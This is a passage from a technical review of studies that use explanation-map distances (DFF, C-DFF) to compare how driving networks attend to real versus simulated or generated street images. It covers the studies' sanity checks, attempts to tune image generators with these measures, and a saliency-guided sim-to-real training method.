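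In the steering model, terrain, wall and sky gained the most weight in the rendered frames, and traffic sign, truck and building lost the most. These are the largest shifts of the three models, though they come from searches that often missed their target. In the drivable-area model, car, pole and wall gained weight, while building, fence and truck lost it. In the lane-line model, wall and sky gained weight, while terrain, fence and traffic sign lost it. Road is not among the largest shifts for any model. This is partly expected from the formula, since road fills many cells and so its average is hard to move.

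The study gives no intervals for these averages, and individual pairs seem to vary widely around them. For the drivable area, the mean C-DFF of 0.000125 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of 0.011 per class, whereas the largest average gain was only 0.003.

*Mechanism Parity*, the November follow-up, does give intervals, calculated by resampling its 96 pairs of real and generated frames. Poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation lost weight in the generated frames, and all four intervals exclude zero. Sky, building and fence gained weight, but their intervals include zero, so the gains may be due to chance. Safaei and colleagues give a single ranking of the classes rather than one per model. If they pooled the three models, steering dominates the ranking, because its shifts are typically about three times as large as those for lane lines.

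The table compares the two studies. A dash means the class's shift was not singled out, and "clear" means the interval excludes zero.

| Class | Rendered: steering | Rendered: drivable area | Rendered: lane lines | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | +0.0094 | +0.0025 | +0.0020 | – |
| Sky | +0.0076 | – | +0.0018 | up, unclear |
| Building | −0.0048 | down | down | up, unclear |
| Fence | – | down | down | up, unclear |
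| Pole | – | +0.0030 | +0.0007 | down, clear |
| Terrain | +0.0097 | – | down | down, clear |
| Traffic sign | −0.0090 | – | down | – |
| Truck | −0.0062 | down | – | – |
| Car | – | +0.0030 | – | – |
| Traffic light | – | – | – | down, clear |
| Vegetation | – | – | – | down, clear |

Sky is the only class whose weight changes in the same direction wherever both studies report it, and its gain on generated frames may be due to chance. The weight of terrain changes in the same direction in both studies for lane lines, but in opposite directions for steering. Buildings and fences lose weight in rendered frames and, if anything, gain it in generated ones. Poles show one of the clear losses in the November study, but they gained weight for two of the three models in the October study.

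Some disagreement is expected, because a graphics engine and a diffusion model make different mistakes and the streets also differ. The November results cover urban roads and an intersection, while the October results apparently cover only the held-out forest road and motorway (they are labelled held-out averages in the discussion but "dataset-level" in a table caption). Given the disagreement, nobody can yet name a class on which driving models generally over-rely in synthetic images.

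The training of the generators further complicates the November result. Safaei and colleagues trained three of the ten generators with a penalty on sky, vegetation, building and terrain, and they acknowledge that the shifts for those three partly reflect it. Of the four classes with clear losses, terrain and vegetation were under the penalty. Poles and traffic lights were not, but they are thin or small objects that fill few grid cells, so their losses are less well supported. Recomputing the ranking for the plain generator alone would remove the doubt about the penalty, and it would take little work because the maps already exist.

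Individual frames can also contradict the ranking. In one pair from the stationary camera, the lane-line model's weight decreased for sidewalk, traffic sign, pole and road and increased for rider, building, terrain and sky. Terrain and traffic light both changed in the opposite direction from their averages. The largest gain was for rider, a class that covers only a few cells, and Safaei and colleagues advise treating such readings as qualitative.

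### Small classes and wrong labels

A thin object rarely fills a cell. YOLOP's cells are 40 pixels wide, so a pole eight pixels wide takes up a fifth of one. If that cell is labeled "pole", four fifths of the weight credited to the pole belongs to whatever is behind it.

Small classes seem to have a large effect on the total. With the plain generator, the average C-DFF for lane lines was 0.0000291, more than twice the average DFF of 0.0000127. Averaging within classes should shrink the differences, because gains and losses inside a class cancel. C-DFF can exceed DFF only if classes that fill less than a nineteenth of the grid (about 13 cells) differ substantially, or if the segmentation model labelled the two frames differently.

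Different labels are the more serious problem, because they can produce a shift even when the driving model's behaviour has not changed. Suppose both images in the four-cell example have the real image's map, so DFF is zero, but Mask2Former labels the heaviest road cell "wall" in the synthetic image. Road then falls from 0.027 to 0.02 and wall rises from 0 to 0.04, and an engineer would conclude that the driving model had begun to rely on walls.

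A segmentation model's performance on Virtual KITTI 2 depends heavily on the scene, even when its average matches the one on real images. Cabon and colleagues ran AdapNet++, an older model also trained on Cityscapes, on the five clones and measured its precision over seven classes that the two label sets share. It averaged 58.2 on the clones and 58.1 on 200 real KITTI images, but it scored 75.5 on the clone of scene 01 and 29.7 on the clone of scene 18, the held-out forest road. The 200 real images don't come from the cloned videos, so the forest road may be just as hard in the photographs. Mask2Former may also do better than AdapNet++ did.

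Safaei and colleagues checked whether segmentation errors on the synthetic frames inflated C-DFF. For a subset of the held-out frames, they kept the maps fixed, replaced Mask2Former's labels on the synthetic side with Virtual KITTI 2's true labels, and recalculated the distance. For the lane-line model, it rose from 0.0000228 to 0.0000252, so segmentation errors had not inflated it.

This is mildly reassuring about the total but is little evidence about the individual classes, since quite different shifts can add up to similar totals. The check also introduces a mismatch. If Mask2Former makes the same mistake on both frames, the mistake largely cancels when the model labels both, but not when true labels replace its output for one of them. Labeling conventions also differ. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* instructs annotators to label tree leaves in front of the sky entirely as tree, whereas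 a renderer may record the sky in the gaps.

The check is weakest for wall, the one class that gained weight for all three models. NAVER LABS Europe's *Virtual KITTI 2 Dataset* lists building and guard rail among its synthetic labels, but not wall, fence or sidewalk. Guard rail is not among Mask2Former's 19 classes, so the model must label it as something else. If it labelled the rail as fence in the photograph and wall in the rendering, fence would lose weight and wall would gain it even if the explanation maps were identical. The October results for the drivable area and lane lines changed in those directions. Whether mislabelling caused this is unknown, but checking the label maps for a few motorway frames would largely settle the question.

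Equivalent labels for the real images do seem to exist, although Safaei and colleagues say they could not repeat the check there because none are available. *STEP* (2021) introduced KITTI-STEP, which labels every pixel of every frame in its KITTI videos with the 19 Cityscapes classes. KITTI's page for the benchmark, *Segmenting and Tracking Every Pixel (STEP) Evaluation*, describes 21 training videos based on the KITTI tracking benchmark, from which Virtual KITTI took its five. One could use those labels for the photographs and Virtual KITTI 2's for the renderings to recalculate the shifts without a segmentation model, at least for the classes that both sets contain. Wall and fence would still need new labels for the synthetic images.

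### What an engineer could change

Safaei and colleagues propose using the class shifts to decide what to fix in the simulator. An engineer would screen the pairs by C-DFF, rank the classes by their shift, adjust the simulator settings that control the top classes, and test again. Neither study reports making such a repair in a renderer.

An engineer should check the labels before changing the simulator, and then change one thing at a time. If the sky matters more to the steering network in the synthetic image than in the photograph, the engineer could alter the cloud texture or the lighting without changing the streets. Virtual KITTI 2 has morning, overcast and sunset versions of each scene, which make a first test easy. If the sky's importance falls towards its value in the photograph in one of these versions, the lighting is a likely cause. If it stays the same in all of them, the engineer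 should look for another cause.

Buildings in Virtual KITTI were placed by hand, so the right fix for them may be to move or remodel a façade rather than improve its materials. Cars are a better guide to rendering quality because their positions came from measurements. The drivable-area model's extra weight on cars (+0.0030) could come from paint, reflections or the shadow beneath the car, each of which the engineer can vary separately. An uncertainty interval for that shift would show whether testing them is worth the effort.

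Safaei and colleagues also suggest permanent limits on how far critical classes such as road, lane and sidewalk may drift, with an alarm when one is exceeded. The Cityscapes classes can't support a separate limit for lanes, because they count the painted markings as road. If a lane-line model shifted all its reliance from the paint to the bare asphalt beside it, the average for road would not change and no alarm would sound. Someone testing lane detection would need a segmentation model that labels the markings separately, and a grid fine enough to separate them from the asphalt.

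## Testing whether the comparison measures what it claims

Two explanation maps can differ because the model relies on different things in the two images. They can also differ because the explanation method responds to the pixels regardless of how the model uses them, or because the counterfactual search happened to end at a different point. The weak correlations between DFF and output agreement are consistent with any of these causes. Safaei and colleagues therefore ran several controls in *Mechanism Parity*.

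### A planted cue

The most direct control trains a network to rely on a known feature and checks whether its map highlights that feature. Safaei and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in the top-left corner. For the patch-reading copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle and the road was unrelated to it, so the network could steer correctly only by using the patch. For the road-reading copy, the brightness was unrelated to the steering angle, so the network had to keep using the road.

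Both copies learned the intended behavior. The patch-reading copy's predictions had a 0.99 correlation with the angle encoded in the patch, and they hardly changed when the road changed and the patch stayed the same. The road-reading copy's predictions had a 0.92 correlation with those of the original network.

Safaei and colleagues then took 60 held-out frames and set the patch in each to encode the original network's own prediction. Output agreement with the original was 0.66 for both copies, so a tester who compared outputs could not have told them apart. (The agreement was equal but not close. If the output is in radians, 0.66 corresponds to a difference of nearly 5 degrees.)

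The maps distinguished the patch-reading copy from the road-reading copy. The patch covers 4.9 per cent of the frame, and the share of map weight on it was 3.5 times that for the patch-reading copy (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 3.8), compared with 0.9 times for the original network and 0.7 times for the road-reading copy. The average DFF between the original and the patch-reading copy was 0.00049, 2.1 times the 0.00023 between the original and the road-reading copy.

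This is the best evidence that DFF rises when a network changes what it relies on. Keeping the architecture fixed mattered because networks of different designs can produce different maps for reasons unrelated to a planted habit. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which examines networks that judge the authenticity of images, found that Grad-CAM maps agreed much less between architectures than within one.

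However, the patch holds only about 17 per cent of the weight (3.5 times 4.9 per cent). The other 83 per cent lies outside it, although the network almost ignores the road. One likely reason is that a network can ignore ordinary changes in the road and still respond to other changes in its pixels. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that searching for a counterfactual is formally the same problem as searching for an adversarial example. The search may find a faint pattern on the asphalt that changes the steering angle but would never appear on a real road. In that case, weight on the asphalt doesn't mean that the network steers by the road.

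The result for individual frames is also of limited use to a tester, because calculating the share of weight on the patch requires knowing where the cue is. In all 60 frames, that share was more than twice as large in the patch-reading copy's map as in the road-reading copy's. DFF doesn't require knowing where the cue is, but Safaei and colleagues give only the averages for it. Real-to-generated distances vary a lot from pair to pair. With the plain generator, the standard deviation for steering (0.000245) is as large as the mean (0.000238), so a single pair with a DFF of 0.0005 is not strong evidence of a change as drastic as the planted one. Fine-tuning may also have made one copy more sensitive overall, which would affect the ratio of 2.1 but not the share of weight on the patch.

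A bright patch in a corner is an easy cue to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Explanation maps revealed the tag and stripes to someone who already suspected them, but worked less well for the blur. When the cue was unknown, no method they tested exposed it reliably, and some maps highlighted a cue the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some methods can detect unknown cues.

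The differences between rendered and real footage are often more like the blur than the tag. Unfamiliar lighting or asphalt texture covers much of the frame, and nobody knows in advance which part of it the network will use. Safaei and colleagues have not yet tried a patch that overlaps the road.

### Changing the images instead of the model

The planted-cue experiment changes the network and keeps the image the same, so it does not test DFF on a fixed network given real and synthetic images. That test would need a frozen network that relies on the road in the real frame and on something else in the synthetic one.

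In a preliminary test, Safaei and colleagues used input gradients to plant shortcuts in synthetic images and found no significant response in DFF or C-DFF. They attribute this to the planting method, because the counterfactual search optimises something different from the gradients. They may be right, but DFF has still not passed the test closest to its intended use.

A cleaner version of the test would use a network trained to rely on the patch when it is present and on the road otherwise. The experimenters would then freeze the network's weights and add the patch only to the synthetic frames. They would also need a control, such as a patch of another colour that the network had learned to ignore. DFF should rise much more for the patch the network relies on than for the control.

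The planted-cue construction failed for the two YOLOP models. Safaei and colleagues say the construction is well defined only when the model outputs a single number. The brightness of a patch can encode a steering angle, but not the outline of a road.

Safaei and colleagues ran a weaker test on all three models. They added a local cue of increasing strength to synthetic images and compared the maps with and without it. DFF rose steadily with the cue's strength for every model. But the models' outputs also shifted, and Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that any change to an image moves DFF. Because the test had no placebo, it shows that DFF responds to changes in the image, but not that it responds to changes in what the model relies on.

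### Checks on the maps themselves

The table collects the checks by task. The last row comes from *C-DFF* and the others from *Mechanism Parity*.

| Check | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | found, 3.5 times chance | construction failed | construction failed |
| Rank correlation with original map, all weights random | 0.56 | undefined | undefined |
| Rank correlation between restarts | 0.824 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
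| Main component of DFF | relocation | magnitude | relocation |
| Agreement with input gradients on which pairs differ most | 0.128 | 0.874 | 0.109 |
| Median distance of search from its target | 0.404 | 0.00145 | 0.00883 |

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the weight-randomisation test, which scrambles a network's layers one after another, starting from the output, and recomputes the saliency map each time. Grad-CAM and plain input gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, failed because its maps were much the same after the scrambling as before.

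For the steering network, the rank correlation between the original map and the map after scrambling fell to 0.44 partway through and was 0.56 at the end. The final figure is high for a network that has learned nothing. Safaei and colleagues attribute it to the image's geometry, which gradient-based explanations are known to follow. Another contributor may be that a counterfactual map contains only absolute values. In the 2018 experiments, the rank correlation for some methods stayed high when the researchers used absolute values but fell to zero when they kept the signs.

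Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why even a faithful map should stay somewhat similar as layers are randomized from the top down. If the lower layers ignore a stretch of grass, randomizing the layers above can't make it relevant. That can explain similarity partway through the test, but not at the end, when the lower layers are random too. The remaining similarity must come from the image, the architecture or the search. For example, the search keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so it can't brighten a white sky, whatever the network's weights.

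The drop is also smaller than it looks, because even an intact network's maps don't match one another perfectly. When Safaei and colleagues restarted the search on the same frame, the steering maps had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.824. If the two checks are comparable, scrambling everything the network has learned lowers the correlation from about 0.82 to 0.56.

A map that partly follows the image will distort comparisons between matched real and synthetic frames. What the model relies on will look more alike than it is where the frames share an outline, and less alike where the renderer changes the brightness or texture. Running the scrambled network on the matched pairs, with all maps scaled to the same total weight, would show how much difference the images alone produce.

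The scrambled YOLOP networks produced nearly constant maps, so a rank correlation is undefined. This is reassuring because a method that only traced edges would still have drawn them. However, the maps could also be flat because the scrambled networks gave the search no usable gradient.

Passing the test would not prove that a map is correct. Binder and colleagues show that maps made of random noise score very well on it, because the noise before scrambling doesn't resemble the noise after. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Sarpong and Commey's survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), classes the test as necessary but not sufficient.

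The restarts are similarly limited because they all use the same objective. They show that the starting point has a modest effect, especially for the YOLOP models, but if the objective favours the wrong pixels, all five maps will highlight them. Changing the pooling grid tests a still later step. On 36 pairs, every grid size that Safaei and colleagues tried put the ten generators in nearly the same order (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, was at least 0.86). Grid size therefore isn't responsible for the order, but this test can't show whether the underlying maps are right, because every grid summarises the same ones.

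Safaei and colleagues also measured how much DFF reflects relocation (weight moving to another place in the map) and magnitude (a change in the map's total weight). Across the three models, DFF's rank correlation was 0.13 to 0.86 with relocation and 0.50 to 0.75 with magnitude. For the drivable area, DFF mainly reflects magnitude.

None of these figures apply to *Quantifying Fidelity*, where Safaei and colleagues used a different search and mention stability checks without giving results.

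### A second explanation method

The most informative check replaces the explanation method. Safaei and colleagues recalculated the distance between maps on the forest road and the motorway, using input gradients instead of counterfactuals. They then tested whether the 600 evaluations for each task ranked in the same order under both methods. The rank correlation was 0.874 for the drivable area, but only 0.128 for steering and 0.109 for lane lines.

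Suppose an engineer can review only the 60 evaluations with the largest distances. If the two methods' rankings are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, the methods would share about 40 of their 60 choices for the drivable area, nine for steering and eight for lane lines. Chance alone would give six. For steering and lane lines, which synthetic frames look suspect therefore depends largely on the explanation method.

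The intervals for the two low correlations exclude zero (0.044 to 0.210 for steering, 0.028 to 0.188 for lane lines). But they were also calculated as if all 600 evaluations were independent, and intervals that account for clustering might well include zero.

With input gradients, the correlations between output agreement and the distance were again weak, at −0.054 for steering, −0.117 for the drivable area and −0.294 for lane lines. Safaei and colleagues take this as a sign that their main finding does not depend on the explanation method. This is weak support, because two noisy, unrelated distances would also both correlate weakly with output agreement.

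Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only when the methods calculate the same quantity, and these two don't. Suppose a model's output is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two pixels. The gradient map gives them weights of 2 and 1. If we ignore the search's penalty on speckle, the smallest total change that raises the output by 0.1 is to raise *a* by 0.05 and leave *b* alone, so the counterfactual weights are 0.05 and 0. Both maps are correct, but only the gradient map shows that *b* matters.

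The two methods can even give opposite results. Sarpong and Commey use the example of an output of 1 − e^(−5x), where x is the feature. At x = 1, the curve has flattened and the slope is only 0.034, so a gradient map would give x almost no weight. But lowering the output by 0.1 requires reducing x from 1 to about 0.45, so a counterfactual map would give it a large weight.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the good result for the drivable area. If the model is less sensitive to a synthetic frame than to the real one, its gradients shrink and larger pixel changes are needed to change its output. Both distances could then rise together, even if the two methods highlighted different parts of the street. DFF for this task mostly reflects magnitude, so this effect may account for much of the 0.874. Scaling every map to the same total weight and repeating the comparison would show whether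 the methods highlight the same parts of the street.

The low figure for steering is compatible with the success of the planted cue, because methods that agree about an obvious cue can disagree about the same model on ordinary images. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner of the image. When the square was present, the highest point of the map fell on it in 96 per cent of saliency maps and all Grad-CAM maps. When the square was absent, the highest point still fell in that corner in 56 per cent of saliency maps and 92 per cent of Grad-CAM maps.

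Disagreement between explanation methods is common outside driving. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86 per cent of responses from a later part of the study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

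For steering, there is a more direct way to choose between the counterfactual and gradient maps. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes a test of an older explanation method, VisualBackProp, in which shifting only the highlighted regions changed the predicted angle almost as much as shifting the whole image. One could run the same test with both kinds of map, on both frames of each matched pair. If shifting the regions highlighted by one method changed the predicted angle much more than shifting those highlighted by the other, that method would deserve more trust.

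### Searches that miss their target

The steering maps have a more basic fault, which is that the altered images often missed the target output. In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues checked 50 synthetic frames per task and measured how far the model's output on the altered image was from the target. The median distance for steering was 0.404, compared with a target offset of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.08.

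*Mechanism Parity* sets the target 0.1 away from the network's own prediction. If *C-DFF* used the same rule, the typical steering search started 0.1 from the target and ended four times as far away, so it either overshot badly or went the wrong way. If the target was instead a fixed angle on the other side of straight ahead, the search may have stalled before reaching it. In either case, the map does not show the smallest change that would shift the steering by 0.1. The study still counts all 50 steering runs as valid, because a run only had to finish without a numerical error and produce a finite map.

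The step size may be the cause. With the settings in *Mechanism Parity*, the optimiser moves nearly every colour value by about 0.03 in its first step, on a scale from 0 to 1. A steering image has 39,600 such values, and many small shifts in a harmful direction can together change the steering angle a lot.

*Mechanism Parity* selects the least altered image that changes the model's output by at least 0.08, which avoids keeping a large alteration when a smaller one would be enough. But the rule counts changes in either direction and sets no upper limit, so an image that turns the car the wrong way, or five times too far, also qualifies.

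Steering results that depend on small differences between maps are therefore provisional. These include the October study's finding that terrain, wall and sky get more weight in rendered frames, and the correlation between DFF and output agreement, which changed sign between studies. The planted-cue result is more reliable because it concerns a large change in a known place and the patch stood out despite the faulty search. Future studies could report each map's distance from the target and exclude pairs in which either search missed.

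The lane-line search works much better than the steering search, with a median distance from the target of 0.009 and maps that are stable across restarts. Yet its maps agree with input gradients no better than the steering search's maps do. Fixing the steering search may therefore not be enough to make its maps agree with input gradients.

### Blocking without certifying

Safaei and colleagues propose using DFF and C-DFF asymmetrically, so that a mismatch can block simulation evidence or send it for review, but a match cannot certify it. The controls support the limit on matches, because DFF can also be low when both maps follow the same outlines, when weight moves within a single grid cell, or when neither search worked properly. The controls give less support for blocking on a mismatch, because a harmless change to the image also raises DFF and, for steering and lane lines, another explanation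 method would block mostly different frames.

The rule is still a sensible way to choose frames for review. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, whereas a false certificate could put a car on the road with a model that follows the wrong cue. Discarding a test result because of a high DFF is harder to justify. If a simulated car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the engineer should find out whether the real one would fail too, even if the maps match badly.

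## Attempts to make explanations agree across domains

If a model's explanation maps differ between real and synthetic images because of a fault in the synthetic ones, correcting the fault should bring the maps closer. This is a better test than another correlation, because the experimenter changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. The Warwick group has tried it twice by adjusting the images, with opposite results. Another group instead trained the driving model to keep its maps stable when the scene's appearance changes.

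### Tuning the images to the model

One way to make explanations agree is to make simulated images look more real. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, tested this using pix2pix and CycleGAN, two networks that restyle simulated frames as photographs. They judged the result by how a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping network behaved, including how far their heat maps differed from those on real images. The benefit varied with the task. Thirteen existing measures of image quality did not consistently track the models' behaviour, but measures fine-tuned for each task did better.

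Cheng and colleagues tuned their generators to a particular detector, choosing the settings that gave the fewest safety-relevant disagreements between real and synthetic images. Those were not always the settings that gave the best match by other standards, such as pixel similarity. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Bridging the Fidelity Gap*, a version of the first DFF study, extended the idea from a model's errors to its explanation maps. Their method minimises a combined loss:

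L = L_recon(x_s, x_r) + β · L_OV(F(x_s), F(x_r)) + λ · L_DFF(x_s, x_r)

The first term measures the distance between the synthetic image x_s and the photograph x_r. The second measures the distance between the frozen model's outputs on the two images, and the third is DFF. The weights β and λ were 0.3 and 0.08.

A small network called the calibrator takes the initial synthetic image and a description of the scene, and predicts settings for the image generator: how closely to follow the layout, how closely to follow the text prompt, which random seed to start from, and small corrections to contrast, brightness and blur. Training requires the real photographs because every term of the loss uses them. After training, the calibrator needs only the synthetic image and the scene description, so a tester could use it for scenes that nobody has filmed.

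On the held-out frames, all three measures improved for all three tasks.

| Task | Similarity to the photograph | Output agreement | DFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.208 | +0.178 | −0.064 |
| Drivable area | +0.187 | +0.208 | −0.025 |
| Lane lines | +0.165 | +0.319 | −0.008 |

Safaei and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss in output agreement of up to 0.005 for steering and 0.010 for the other tasks, but output agreement did not fall. However, they give no intervals for the falls in DFF, and the fall for lane lines is very small compared with the calibration set's 90th percentile of 0.582.

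The average fall in DFF for steering, 0.064, is suspiciously large. DFF cannot be negative, so the average must have started at 0.064 or higher, yet 90 per cent of the calibration pairs scored below that. Either the held-out frames were much worse than the calibration frames, or a few frames with very high distances account for most of the improvement. The median change would show which explanation is correct.

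Safaei and colleagues also give results for the motorway frame on which the steering angles nearly agreed but the maps did not. The table shows the DFF for this frame only as an illustration, since one frame can't show what usually happens.

| Task | Before tuning | Tuned for output agreement only | Tuned with the combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.361 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Drivable area | 0.541 | 0.630 | 0.577 |
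| Lane lines | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.635 |

For the drivable area, tuning for output agreement cut the output error by 74 per cent but moved the maps further apart. The combined loss also moved them apart, though by less. For lane lines, leaving DFF out of the loss gave a slightly lower DFF than including it, and Safaei and colleagues report the same result across the held-out frames. The steering maps became closer, but the distance between them, 0.229, was still more than twice the 95th-percentile threshold. Tuning for steering agreement alone failed, leaving the two predicted angles 36 degrees apart.

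The bigger problem is the baseline. In the single-frame test, and apparently in the held-out results too, the "before" image is the Virtual KITTI 2 rendering and the "after" image comes from a diffusion model tuned to resemble the photograph, so the comparison changes both the kind of image and the loss. Since the new images were much closer to the photographs, DFF might have fallen just as far without the DFF term. A generator tuned only to reproduce the photographs would have shown whether it did, but Safaei and colleagues report no such control.

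### Retraining the generators

The plain generator in *Mechanism Parity*, the November 2026 study, is a control of this kind. Safaei and colleagues trained the other nine generators in the 96-pair benchmark with extra terms in the loss. Three used output agreement, three used DFF, and three used C-DFF, which their October paper had used only for diagnosis. Each group had one generator for each driving task. This time they retrained the whole ControlNet instead of adjusting a few settings.

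The next table gives the average DFF of each guided generator on the task it was trained for, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Plain generator | Guided by output agreement | Guided by DFF | Guided by C-DFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 23.8 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Drivable area | 15.0 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Lane lines | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.34 |

All three generators trained to lower DFF had a higher average DFF than the plain generator, by 41 per cent for steering, 4 per cent for the drivable area and 8 per cent for lane lines.

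Safaei and colleagues compared each guided generator with the plain one using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 96 differences by size and tests whether the falls outweigh the rises. They then applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when many tests are run. No guided generator improved significantly on the plain one for any task. They calculated effect size as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so negative values mean closer maps. Even the best guided generator for each task had an effect size of only +0.05 for steering, −0.11 for the drivable area and +0.02 for lane lines.

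Guidance may still have an effect. The intervals around the effect sizes reach about 0.25 in either direction, and Safaei and colleagues describe the result as a null at limited power. If two generators' steering distances on the same frame have a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that cutting the average DFF by a third would give an effect size of about −0.32, which 96 pairs would probably be enough to detect. Cutting it by a tenth would give about −0.10, which would probably go undetected.

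The three generators guided by the steering network failed. Their structural similarity to the target image averaged about 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the plain generator. Safaei and colleagues ran them on 12 more frames to check that the failure was not limited to a few images, and all 36 pictures failed a simple test of resemblance to the target. The researchers blame an unstable training objective, because the generators guided by the other two tasks still drew recognisable streets. The faulty counterfactual search for steering can't be the whole explanation, because the generator guided only by output agreement also failed, and its loss did not involve the search.

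The failed generators did not improve steering agreement, which they were trained to do. They scored between 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.36 for the plain generator. Some of their other scores were good, however. The one guided by steering DFF had the highest drivable-area agreement of all ten (0.58, against 0.38 for the plain generator), and the one guided by steering output had the lowest C-DFF for lane lines. A generator can therefore score well with a driving model without drawing the street properly, which is a reason to be wary of using such scores as a training signal.

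### Why the two results differ

Safaei and colleagues name two differences between their studies that might explain the conflict. The first study adjusted a few settings, while the second retrained the whole ControlNet, which may be a harder optimisation problem. The second study also used a smaller and stricter set of test frames. As described, the experiments also differ in other ways that could matter as much.

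| | First study | November study |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Generator settings, according to the text | All ControlNet weights |
| Image to reproduce | The photograph | The Virtual KITTI rendering |
| Explanation method | Mask and filler | Direct changes to pixels |
| Compared with | Uncalibrated synthetic frames | A generator trained without guidance |
| Test frames | 425 | 96 |

The choice of target image for reconstruction may matter. In the first study, every term of the loss pulled the synthetic image towards the photograph. In the second, the reconstruction term pulled the synthetic image towards a rendering, while the DFF term pulled the model's map for it towards its map for the photograph. If the rendering makes the maps differ, these two terms conflict.

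Safaei and colleagues also trained the November generators on a cruder version of DFF. To save time, they shortened the counterfactual search during training and made it reverse the sign of the output, a larger change than the shift of 0.1 used in the final evaluation. A generator could therefore lower DFF in training without lowering it in the final evaluation.

It is unclear whether the first study changed the generator's weights. Its text describes the calibrator and states that no gradients pass through the driving model, but its pseudocode appears to train the ControlNet by backpropagation for 22,000 steps, with DFF computed at every third step. If the pseudocode is right, both studies retrained the generator, and the first of the two proposed explanations fails. If the text is right, it is unclear how DFF influenced settings such as contrast, because the calibrator learned them by gradient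 descent and a gradient from the DFF term would have to pass through the driving model.

Safaei and colleagues propose running the lightweight calibrator on the 96 pairs. If it lowered DFF there, the stricter frames could not explain the null result. If it did not, the difficulty of retraining a whole ControlNet could not be the only reason. But showing that DFF itself contributes would require two more versions of the calibrator, one trained without the DFF term and one trained with DFF computed from the wrong photograph's map. The improvement could be attributed to the explanation only if the version trained with the correct maps beat both. Scoring the results with input gradients as well would show whether the images had improved or had only been fitted to the counterfactual search.

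### Training the driving model

Adjusting the images leaves the model unchanged, which is necessary for testing that model. A developer who is still building a model can instead train it to rely on things that look alike in simulation and on the road. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier method of this kind, which masks the image according to an explanation map and encourages the model to base its estimates on the pixels with the highest weight.

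In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to driving. Their method, XFD, trains a policy (a network that turns camera images into wheel commands) by reinforcement learning, using rewards for the policy's own driving. The policy never sees a real image during training. They tested it in Duckietown, a miniature town where small wheeled robots follow model roads.

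1. Train a teacher policy in a simulator that randomly varies the look of the scene, then freeze it.
2. Start a new student policy on unaltered simulator images, and wait until its average reward passes a threshold.
3. For each image, compute the teacher's explanation map with DeepLIFT, a method that traces the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference input back to the pixels. Scale the map from 0 to 1.
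4. Split the image into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform. Change the strength of the waves (the amplitude), keep their positions (the phase), and rebuild the image.
5. Blend the rebuilt image with the original, so that the regions most important to the teacher change least.
6. Train the student on the blended images, making the changes stronger as training proceeds.

Changing the amplitude mostly alters colour, lighting and texture, while the phase preserves outlines such as the edges of the lane. The blending rule is

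Ĩ = I + (1 − A) · (I_F − I)

where I is the original image, I_F is the rebuilt one and A is the teacher's map. A pixel with a weight of 0.9 gets a tenth of the change, and a pixel with a weight of 0.1 gets nine tenths.

The student's loss has three terms besides the one for driving reward. The first keeps its steering commands on the altered image close to the teacher's on the original. The second penalises the student for putting map weight where the teacher puts little, and the third rewards it for a map with the same overall pattern as the teacher's. The method depends on the teacher using relevant parts of the image. If the teacher steers by a wall behind the road, XFD protects the wall from change and trains the student to use it too.

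Yao and colleagues compared XFD with the teacher and with a basic policy not prepared for real images. They trained all three on one simulated map, then tested each on three simulated and two real maps, with ten runs for each task on each map. The table gives the average distance driven before a run ended, presumably in metres.

| Policy | Simulated, lane following | Simulated, obstacles | Real, lane following | Real, obstacles |
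|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.96 | 7.10 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Teacher | 9.95 | 9.58 | 3.49 | 2.81 |
| XFD | 11.04 | 11.06 | 9.95 | 9.86 |

On the real roads, XFD drove about three times as far as its teacher. The real maps correspond to two of the simulated maps. When following the lane, XFD drove 90 per cent as far on the real maps as it did in simulation, compared with 36 per cent for the teacher.

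The gains in simulation are less clear. On the first simulated map, the basic policy drove 10.95 and XFD 11.39, but XFD strayed more than twice as far from the centre of the lane (0.080 against 0.033). Yao and colleagues say that the other policies often seem to stay closer to the centre because their runs end early, but all three policies drove almost equally far on this map, so that can't explain the difference here. XFD may have driven farther because it took a wider line or went faster.

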